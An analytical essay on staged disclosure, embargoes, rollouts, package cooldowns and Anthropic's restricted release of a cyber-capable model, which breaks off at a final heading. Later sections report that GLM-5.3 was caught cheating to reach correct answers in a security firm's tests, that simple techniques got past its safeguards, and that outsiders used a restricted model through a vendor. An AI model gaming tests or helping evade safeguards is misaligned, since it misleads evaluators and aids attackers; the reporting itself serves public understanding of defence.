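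Maintainers had been describing the faster rediscovery in the days before Dirty Frag became public. On 28 April Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, asked other developers how they were coping with reports from researchers who used AI (Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Clemens Lang of Red Hat replied that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, described seeing duplicate reports of kernel flaws within the few days it takes to merge a fix. A week later Willy Tarreau, who works on the kernel's security reports, described up to three reports of one issue within two days (Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*).

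Kaufman gives the example of Chen, who reported the ESP flaw nine hours after Kim. This is weaker evidence about AI than the maintainers' reports, because Copy Fail had just drawn attention to this kind of flaw and two people might well have looked in the same place without AI. The published timeline also does not record which tools either used.

A simple model shows why faster rediscovery matters so much for a long embargo. Suppose that other people find the flaw at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and that a share m of them are attackers. The chance that at least one attacker finds it during an embargo of T days is

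1 − e^(−mλT)

With invented rates, and one finder in 20 being an attacker, the results are:

| Average time between finders | Length of embargo | Chance that anyone else finds it | Chance that an attacker finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90 days | 22% | 1% |
| 10 days | 90 days | More than 99% | 36% |
| 10 days | 7 days | 50% | 3% |

A 90-day embargo is fairly safe when finders are rare, but it is likely to fail when they turn up every ten days, though a week of secrecy is still reasonable then. The real value of m is unknown, because attackers don't submit duplicate reports. Finders also tend to arrive in clusters, as they did after Copy Fail, and then even a week may be too long.

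To test whether models could recognise a quiet fix, Kaufman showed the ESP fix to Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-Thinking 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with no access to search, and asked each whether it looked like a security patch. Given the full public record of the change, all three immediately identified it as one. Given only the changed lines of code, Gemini's answer was a definite yes, ChatGPT's was probably yes and Claude's was probably no.

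Kaufman ran each test once and warned readers against comparing the models on that basis. A bigger limitation is that he had no control group of ordinary changes, so a model that labeled every change a security fix would have passed. The rate of false alarms matters a lot to an attacker. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes fix serious flaws, and that a model catches 9 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 990. Of the 108 changes it flags, one in 12 fixes a serious flaw. Even with that many false alarms, an attacker would read about 12 changes to find each serious fix, instead of 100.

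Stanley also worried about a slower leak, through model training. Developers increasingly use AI services to write patches and advisories, and the operators may train later models on what the developers type in. According to iTnews, the developer Greg Dahlman replied that embargoes last at most 14 days, far less than the training cycle of a large model, so the secret is unlikely to leak that way before the embargo ends. That seems right for Linux, though a 90-day embargo would leave less margin.

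### How long should the secret last?

The case for long embargoes is that fixes take time and publication helps attackers immediately. ROI AI, a vendor that joined the discussion, argued that private reports let open-source teams work to their own timetable, without the time pressure of public ones. It also doubted that duplicates were common, since it had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. The developer Jacob Bachmeyer answered that many maintainers have stopped replying to poor AI reports, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that duplicates are rare (Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Long embargoes make most sense for a flaw that took unusual skill to find and will take months to repair. Tarreau accepts that some flaws found with AI are of this kind, because a skilled user may have done most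 of the work.

Kaufman prefers very short embargoes that get shorter over time. He thinks long ones can make a flaw seem less urgent than it is and limit who can work on the fix. He also expects AI to speed up defenders, so embargoes that were once too short to be useful may now be long enough. Dahlman, who is less hopeful, argues that AI has made flaws much easier to find without making fixes equally easy or fast, and that shortening or dropping embargoes does nothing about that imbalance. Kroah-Hartman agreed with Dahlman.

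Bachmeyer would refuse embargoes altogether for flaws found with AI. He argues that a single attacker with a similar tool is enough to put an exploit into use, and that nobody can know who else has run the same search. Handling a flaw in private also takes extra work, which can delay the patch. But in the model above, the chance that an attacker knows about the flaw is 3 percent with a week's embargo and nearly 100 percent with an immediate announcement. Publishing at once is still the better choice if it brings a fix much sooner, or if the flaw is so easy to find that the chance under an embargo is really far higher than 3 percent.

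Kernel developers have traditionally fixed flaws in public without drawing attention to them, and told as few people as possible. In a social-media thread with Kroah-Hartman and others, one participant argued that every early-warning list leaks, since governments would not otherwise allow such lists to exist. The same person asked whether the whole world should be on the list if the whole world runs on open-source software. Another participant, zmanion, proposed a compromise in which the distributions get a week's notice of any bug that clearly affects security, and argued that a leak would be no worse than never telling them. That is true only if the leak doesn't reach attackers before the fix would have, but when the fix is already on a public list, a leak can reveal little more.

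Dirty Frag is strongest as evidence against quiet fixes, because the exploit came directly from one. It is weaker evidence against short embargoes. If Kim had told the distributions about the ESP flaw on 30 April, when he posted his patch, the 14-day limit would have run until 14 May, a week after the maintainers merged the fix. The distributions would have had that week to prepare, or at least to plan which components to switch off. For the RxRPC flaw, which still had no fix on 8 May, the limit would have been much tighter.

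### What changed after May

On 6 May, the day before Dirty Frag became public, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, proposed a rule that any security bug found by AI be treated as public. He argued that a bug found with standard AI tools is not secret, and that keeping it off public lists only makes it harder to deal with. Tarreau thought this was "only 99.9% true" and wanted an exception for rare finds, though he admitted that most reporters wrongly believe their own find is rare.

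Tarreau drafted the text on 8 May, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the changes four days later, according to their correspondence. Under the rule, people who find a bug with AI assistance "must treat it as public", on the grounds that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The rule has no explicit exception for rare finds. Reporters must not publish a reproducer, the material that triggers the bug, and should only mention that they have one so that maintainers can ask for it privately. This keeps a ready-made attack away from people who couldn't write their own, but the protection will weaken as AI tools get better at producing attacks from a description.

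Torvalds drew attention to the new documentation when he announced a test version of the kernel later that month. He wrote that bugs detected by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" (reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security*, 2026). He was also tired of duplicate reports. Reporters on a private list can't see what others have already sent, so maintainers spend their time pointing people to existing fixes. The rule therefore serves to reduce maintainers' workload as well as to protect users, and it was still in the documentation in September.

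Embargoes are still in use. A week after Dirty Frag, another kernel flaw became public less than three and a half hours after the distributions heard of it, five days ahead of schedule. From June to October, though, Openwall logged ten reports of Linux flaws to the distributions' list, and none of their embargoes ended more than a few hours early. These embargoes lasted between two and just over seven days. Short embargoes can evidently still hold, at least for the flaws that researchers choose to report this way. The log doesn't include flaws that went straight to a public list under the new rule.

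Across all projects that use the list, the median embargo was 6.7 days from January to October 2026. It was 7.0 days from January to July 2025, according to Openwall (2025). The monthly median fell to 2.1 days in September 2026 and 5.0 in October, but those months had only 9 and 22 reports, too few to call this a trend. These figures cover only the last stage, when distributions prepare their updates. Developers may have known about a flaw for weeks or months by then.

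Other projects have changed less in practice than the debate suggests. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Alan Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, wrote in May that the developers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that run the internet's address system, seemed to agree with Stanley about flaws found by AI. But BIND and Unbound were still giving the distributions one or two days' private notice in October, and BIND's notice had been about as short in 2025. OpenStack, the cloud software that Stanley's foundation supports, still used embargoes of roughly one to two weeks.

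Some embargoes still end early. In August, a researcher planned a week-long embargo on a flaw in a set of basic system tools, but it ended after a day because the flaw was already public. In October, an embargo on a compromise of web security certificates was planned for 14 days but lasted less than one.

The kernel's documentation also still advises researchers to wait for an accepted fix before contacting the distributions. This matters less for flaws found with AI, because the distributions can read the public report themselves. But if a person finds a flaw without AI, the patch can still sit on a public list for a week before the distributions know what it is for.

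## Software fixes that reach some users before others

Vendors often send a fix to a few users first, in case the update is faulty. CrowdStrike, a security firm, skipped that step on 19 July 2024, and a bad update to its software crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already released new versions of its software in stages, but not its quick updates about new threats. The company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. By then it had hit 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of those devices and caught the fault there, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company promised to stagger its quick updates too.

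A staged rollout of a security fix leaves some users exposed for longer. Attackers can work out the flaw from the fix, as SiCk did with Dirty Frag, while users still waiting for the update have the old code. Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* warns that attacking people who haven't updated gets "easier and cheaper" once a fix is available.

In Google's Chrome browser, the aim of delivering security fixes quickly conflicts with the aim of trying updates on a few users first. In August 2026, Google released Chrome 153 for Android to a small percentage of users and planned to reach the rest over the next few days (Google, 2026). Almost all Chrome updates contain security fixes, so users who are still waiting usually lack some. Chrome's source code is also largely public, so attackers can often read a fix before any user has it. Google calls the period between the public fix and the installed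 update the patch gap. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) explains that in 2023 Google introduced weekly security updates to narrow this gap and an early release to a few users to improve quality.

AI has made the gap more important. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, and language models now draft most of the fixes. Each fix may also give attackers a clue about the bug it repairs. Since September, Google has released a new version every two weeks instead of every four. It was also testing two security releases a week in July, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026).

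In the timing condition (P > D + H + R), the delay in a staged rollout is the hold, H. The vendor already knows about the flaw, so D is zero. Suppose most users get the fix after five days and take another day to install it. Attackers who need ten days to turn the patch into an exploit are too late, but if they need only one day, most users are exposed for five days.

### How fast attackers can use a patch

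The security analyst Himanshu Anand reported in 2026 that he used a language model to help him build a working exploit in 30 minutes from patches for React, a widely used framework for websites. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, this used to take experienced specialists days. Anand has more than a decade of security experience and described only one exploit, so 30 minutes isn't a typical time. But a vendor planning a rollout of several days has to worry more about the fastest attackers than the typical ones.

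The React team published a patch for an earlier flaw on 3 December 2025, and a working exploit was public about 30 hours later, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* by Davidson (2025), who discovered the flaw. Someone may have had a private exploit sooner. Researchers who studied the patch found two more flaws, which React (2025) announced the following week, so people who had updated promptly had to update again.

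Uneven timing helped defenders in that case. Davidson had reported the flaw privately four days before the patch. According to CyberScoop, Vercel and many other affected providers used that time to add protections to their own platforms. Their customers therefore had some protection before attackers could study the patch.

### How an average time can be negative

Some published averages suggest that attackers no longer need to wait for a patch. On 23 July 2026 the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks exploited flaws, reported a mean time to exploit of minus 8 hours, down from 21.5 days for 2025. Geenens (2026), in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*, took this to mean that the window between disclosure and attack had closed.

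The project calculates a flaw's time to exploit by subtracting the date of disclosure from the date of the first known exploitation. If attackers use a flaw 30 days before its disclosure, its time to exploit is −30 days. Flaws that attackers use before disclosure are called zero-days, and a few that were exploited long before disclosure can outweigh many ordinary flaws in the mean. For example, if five flaws have times of −30, 1, 2, 3 and 4 days, the median is 2 days but the mean is −4 days, even though attackers exploited four of the five only after disclosure.

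The example shows that a negative mean doesn't imply that most of the tracked flaws are zero-days, contrary to what Geenens, who works for the security vendor Radware, wrote. The same is true after the project trims its mean by dropping the highest and lowest 5 percent of values. With 100 flaws in the same proportions as the example, trimming would only change the mean from minus 4 days to minus 3. This contradicts the argument by StackHawk, another vendor, that the trimmed mean can turn negative only if the bulk of the flaws were exploited before disclosure.

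The project also counts zero-days directly, and that count does show a majority, more than 80 percent in July. However, Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* classes a flaw as a zero-day even if it was first exploited on the day of disclosure, so some of these flaws may have been attacked only after they became public.

A bigger problem is that the project counts from the day a flaw appears in the US National Vulnerability Database, which can be later than the real disclosure. If a vendor publishes a patch on Monday, attackers exploit the flaw on Wednesday and the database adds it on Friday, the time to exploit is minus 2 days, even though the attackers had a patch to study. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, compared the project's 320 zero-days for 2024 with 89 in VulnDB, a commercial database that records actual disclosure dates. Jericho works on VulnDB and so has an interest in the comparison.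 Jericho also admits that the skew is nearly impossible to prove without the project's raw data, but the criticism of the dates is sound either way.

Exploitation in recent years also looks faster than it is because the slow cases haven't happened yet. If attackers first use a flaw from 2018 in 2021, it counts as a three-year delay in the 2018 figures, but a flaw from June 2026 that they will first use in 2029 isn't in the data yet. The 2026 figures also covered only 44 flaws as of May, and the mean was still positive, at 2.4 days.

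Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, measures from the release of the patch instead. Help Net Security reported Mandiant's averages for 2018, 2024 and 2025 in *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and the 2023 average in *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

| Year | Zero Day Clock: mean time from disclosure | Mandiant: mean time from patch |
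|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 830 days | 63 days |
| 2023 | 127 days | 5 days |
| 2024 | 53 days | −1 day |
| 2025 | 21 days | −7 days |

Both series fall steeply, so the direction is probably right. The size of the fall depends heavily on the method, since the two averages for 2018 differ by more than two years. AI is also not responsible for all of the fall. Kutscher (2026) wrote in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and systemic failures.

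Neither average is much use for judging staged updates. When attackers use a flaw before any patch exists, a faster rollout can't prevent the first attacks, though it can shorten later ones. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant studied, attackers used 97 before a patch was available and 41, the ones relevant here, only afterwards (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*).

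StackHawk quotes Google figures for such flaws: attackers exploited 12 percent within a day of the patch, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. Those percentages match 5, 12 and 23 flaws out of 41, so they very probably describe the 2023 sample. On these figures, a one-week delay would have left the last users open to attack in about three cases out of ten. That share may well be higher now, if other people can do what Anand did. But it applies only to flaws that attackers exploited, which are roughly 1.5 percent of published flaws according to the Zero Day Clock.

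### Microsoft's early warnings and the SharePoint attacks

Vendors can also share information about flaws in stages. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given selected security firms details of flaws before the public gets them. The firms sign non-disclosure agreements and use the time to prepare protections for their customers. The programme works like an embargo with a larger closed group, and if a member leaks the details, attackers get the same head start.

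In July 2025 attackers broke into SharePoint servers, which organisations use to store and share documents. The dates made some people suspect a leak:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates the main flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin |
| 24 June, 3 July and 7 July | Microsoft notifies MAPP members |
| 7 July | The earliest attempted attacks that Microsoft later found |
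| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch, which attackers manage to bypass |
| 18 July | One group begins to deploy ransomware |
| 19 July | Microsoft warns publicly of active attacks |
| 20 August | Microsoft announces limits on Chinese firms' access to MAPP |

The notification dates come from Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, as quoted in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft (2025) attributed the attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group that it believed, with moderate confidence, was based in China. Cyber Security News reported that Eye Security, which first detected the attacks, found more than 400 compromised systems.

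Childs told Reuters that the "likeliest scenario" was that someone in MAPP had used the information to create the exploits. The attempts began on the day of the last notice, and most of the attack traffic came from China, where some members were based. Microsoft had already expelled one member, the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPtech, in 2012 for leaking exploit code from the programme.

The evidence for a leak is circumstantial, though the early attacks and the inadequate first patch are well established. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* put the first attempts "just hours" after the notice, but Microsoft and Childs gave only dates, so the attempts could have come first. A leak could also have followed one of the two earlier notices. Attackers might have found the flaw themselves or learned of it some other way after the May contest. They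 can't have learned of it from the patch, which came out a day after the first attempts, though studying the patch may have helped them bypass it. Microsoft investigated a possible leak but declined to name any firm.

Microsoft changed the programme anyway. Firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, now receive only a general written description instead of working exploit code, according to Paganini (2025) in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. The rule therefore covers firms that might pass on details because the law requires it, as well as firms that break their agreements. It also gives honest firms in those countries less to work with, which may leave their customers less protected. A description can still point an attacker towards the flaw, so the rule, like the Linux kernel's rule on reproducers,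 will become less effective as AI improves.

### Waiting periods for new packages

The newest version of a software package is sometimes the dangerous one. A package is a ready-made component that programmers build into their own software, usually from a public registry such as npm. In September 2025 an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together get more than 2 billion downloads a week. npm removed the malicious versions after about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, but automatic update tools can pick up a new version within minutes.

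A waiting period, or cooldown, makes such tools ignore any version released too recently. The developer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025. Eight of the ten attacks he examined had a window of less than a week (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package managers need to cool down*). Many tools now offer the setting. In July 2026, GitHub made three days the default for Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates. Elsewhere, the delay ranges from two hours, for Microsoft code editor extensions, to 21 days, for automatic upgrades from the security firm Snyk.

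Suppose a team waits seven days before installing any new release. At noon on 1 March, an attacker publishes a poisoned package, and the registry removes it within a day. The team is safe because its tools would not have installed the package until 8 March. Also at noon on 1 March, another project publishes an urgent security fix, and the team waits until 8 March to install that too. If attackers have an exploit after 30 hours, as happened with React, the wait leaves the team exposed for 5 days and 18 hours.

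Exempting security fixes closes most of that window. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) states that security updates still go ahead immediately, so a team using Dependabot would get the proposed fix on 1 March. But a tool can exempt a fix only if somebody has labelled it as a security fix. Fixes that Linux developers publish without comment would wait the full seven days while attackers could read them.

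Exemptions also give attackers a reason to make a poisoned release look urgent. One participant in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, a forum thread started by carlana, imagined false news about a vulnerability leading users to bypass their own waiting period and install the attacker's version. Errors in measuring a version's age can also let a new release through too early. For one type of package, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying code change, not the release. Nesbitt points out that a version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday would pass a seven-day wait.

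A waiting period also does little against patient attackers, because it only stops attacks that somebody notices quickly. GitHub acknowledges that waiting offers little protection against dormant backdoors, compromised build systems or maintainers who turn to sabotage.

### Who installs first?

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait before installing a new package rely on others to install it first and get hacked. If only victims discovered poisoned packages and everyone waited seven days, nobody would discover a poisoned package during the wait, and it would reach everyone on the eighth day.

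Woodruff replied in carlana's thread that the people who wait are mainly relying on security companies, which scan new packages because finding malware is good for business. Scanners had detected the recent attacks on the packages Trivy and LiteLLM. Some users were hacked, but Woodruff argued that timely detection hadn't depended on them. If that is generally true, a waiting period would still work even if everyone adopted it. Two attacks aren't enough to establish that, but they do show that detection doesn't always require a victim.

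Another participant, who installs new versions quickly, was happy for others to wait because an attack that reaches only a few early users is less profitable, so attackers have less reason to try it. Someone else compared waiting periods to a gradual rollout in which users choose their own group. Paterson answered that people who happened to install LiteLLM at the wrong moment had not chosen a higher risk but were "just naive and unlucky".

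Paterson would rather have the registry hold every new version in a queue, where scanners could examine it before anyone could install it. This would also protect users who have never heard of waiting periods. The Linux distribution Debian already does something similar, holding new packages for two to ten days before they reach its testing version. Woodruff agreed that a queue was the more correct solution, but thought it would be much harder to organise.

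Urgent fixes are again the difficulty, because a registry with a queue would have to decide which releases could skip it, and a wrong decision would affect everyone. Debian has a security team to speed up urgent fixes and a limited set of trusted maintainers. Anyone can publish on npm or its Python equivalent, PyPI, so the registries' staff would have far more requests to judge, some of them from attackers.

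## Restricted release of an AI model: Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies can also release a product to some users before others. In early 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had a new model that could find flaws in widely used software and write exploits for them with almost no human help. Such a model could help people repair software or break into it. Anthropic chose a restricted release, giving access only to a vetted group, so that the group could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

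Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to write exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that the model could turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and then join these into a complete one, and gives this as one of the main reasons for the restriction.

The plan works for a given flaw only if defenders finish repairing it before attackers get an equally capable model. This is the timing condition, P > D + H + R, where P is the time until attackers have such a model, D is the time defenders take to find the flaw, H is any wait before they report it, and R is the time it takes to write a patch and get users to install it.

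Suppose attackers will have an equally capable model after 150 days. Defenders find a flaw after 30 days, reviewers take 60 days to check it, and the patch takes 44 days to write and install. The repair is complete on day 134, 16 days before attackers have the model. If the reviewers take 90 days, the repair is complete on day 164, 14 days after attackers have it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with a programme for using it defensively, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 11 named outside partners were seven large technology companies (Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Broadcom), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100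 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, some of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into it.

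The successors, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, have also gone only to vetted users, while the public gets versions called Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with safeguards in Fable that block or limit its work in risky areas.

Fable 5 was public by 12 June, ten days after Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of, including itself, had yet built strong enough safeguards for such a release. Anthropic says testers had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, so work on them was presumably well advanced when it made that statement.

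On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but argued that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details, so it is hard to judge which side was right.

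About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 of them regained access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed. He explained that officials had been working with Anthropic on Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

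For those weeks, one safeguard suspended another, because the order kept vetted defenders from using Mythos 5. It did nothing to slow developers abroad, and the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released a strong new model the next day. The damage to defenders may have been modest, since the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, and partners who still had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it.

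### Unauthorised use on launch day

Every organisation that can use a restricted model, and every supplier that handles it, adds another way for access to leak. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced, through an Anthropic vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

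Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment.

Everything else comes from Bloomberg's account. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story appeared (Fortune (2026)). Outsiders don't know what the group asked the model to do, or whether anyone else gained access the same way. The demonstration is good evidence that the restriction failed, but there is no sign that criminals benefited. If Anthropic first learned of the access from Bloomberg, detection took about two weeks.

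A larger group makes such failures more likely. If each of n organisations has a chance p of letting an outsider in, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each organisation had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the model, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be 39 percent with 50 organisations and 87 percent with 200. Anthropic's security requirements should lower the risk from each organisation, but a bigger group also repairs more software. The group with early access needs to be large enough to do the repairs and small enough to keep the model from leaking, and nobody knows whether any size satisfies both.

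### More flaws found than fixed

Mythos Preview found flaws very quickly. Anthropic said in a 22 May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Fixing flaws was harder than finding them, and Anthropic's public dashboard shows how much harder for open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

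| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, the November backlog would take nearly four years to clear even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports are false alarms or describe bugs that don't need fixing.

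Many findings haven't reached a maintainer. By November the Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. The firms had judged 6,009 to be real but reported only 1,862. Anthropic blames limited capacity, though other people had already reported some of the remaining real findings. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them.

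The review is the hold, H, in the timing condition. It exists for a good reason, since maintainers were already struggling with poor AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to report more slowly to give them time to write patches. In May, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes flaws not yet patched, which were 455 of the 530 reported.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the project's published records when it was nearly five months old and found that they didn't match. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3 percent there. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about flaws, but anyone can check these comparisons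 against the ledger.

Individual maintainers may also see worse results than the overall figures suggest. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl. Mythos reported five flaws in curl, and only one turned out to be a vulnerability. The security firms' 94 percent confirmation rate comes from a much larger sample, but it measures only whether a flaw was real, and a maintainer also has to decide whether it matters.

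A backlog of unpatched flaws doesn't itself make software weaker, because the flaws were there before anyone found them. It becomes dangerous if the list leaks or attackers find the same flaws independently. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were already finding some of them. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that a period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly "presents new risks".

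Companies that own their code can fix it much faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. One release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic says the difference arises because companies are fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

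### How soon other models caught up

OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview within a few weeks. On 30 April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), a difference too small to rank the models. Two weeks later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic had regained some of its lead (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

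GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so people use it through OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI can refuse requests or close accounts. Attackers gain more from an open-weight model because anyone can download its parameters and run it themselves, and the developer can no longer refuse requests or close accounts.

GLM-5.2, the model that Z.ai released on 13 June, was open-weight. SecureWorld's *Alert* cites tests in which GLM-5.2 found flaws about as well as Mythos. But on a set of narrow cyber tasks, AISI rated it level with Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model from February. The two results come from different tests, and neither shows that GLM-5.2 could carry out an attack as well as Mythos.

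Its successor, GLM-5.3, came closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares its scores with those of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on the same tests:

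| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, the ability that had worried Anthropic. Its scores may also overstate its ability. The security firm Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating to get correct answers in some of the firm's tests, though it also saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

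Z.ai also restricted its model briefly, letting vetted security partners evaluate it for two weeks before release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary arrangement with the lasting registration that Anthropic and OpenAI require for their most capable cyber models. In Anthropic's May figures, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, so a two-week restricted release would leave defenders no time to find the flaws or install the patches.

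By the end of September, Anthropic considered the head start over. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never past those of the Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so its comparison deserves some caution. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also assessed GLM-5.3 and found it to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

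Defenders had about three weeks after the April announcement before a rival closed model came close to Mythos Preview on one test, and nearly five months before an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came close at finding flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights came out about three months after that forecast, but they came from only one company.

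### Did defenders use the head start?

Large software companies used Mythos well because they had the staff to fix what it found and could send the fixes straight to their customers. A few hundred repairs in a browser protect many people who have never heard of the model.

Most of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source code had not been patched when GLM-5.3's weights came out. In May, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had already found nearly 3,900 of these flaws. When Garrity checked the dashboard around the time of the GLM-5.3 release, it listed 421 patched flaws of all severities. Even if all 421 were serious, they would make up only about 11 percent of the estimate, and some users would not yet have installed the patches.

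The months of restriction also gave Anthropic time it needed to build safeguards for a public version. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company first had models of this class in February and held them back from general release until June. He estimated, while defending the company against a critic, that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*).

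Attacks prevented would be a better measure than patches, but they are hard to count because nobody can tell who would have exploited a flaw that no longer exists. On the available figures, the head start was useful but much too short for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The backlog grew throughout, so a longer head start would have helped only if the patches had also come faster.

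### Arguments for and against restricted release

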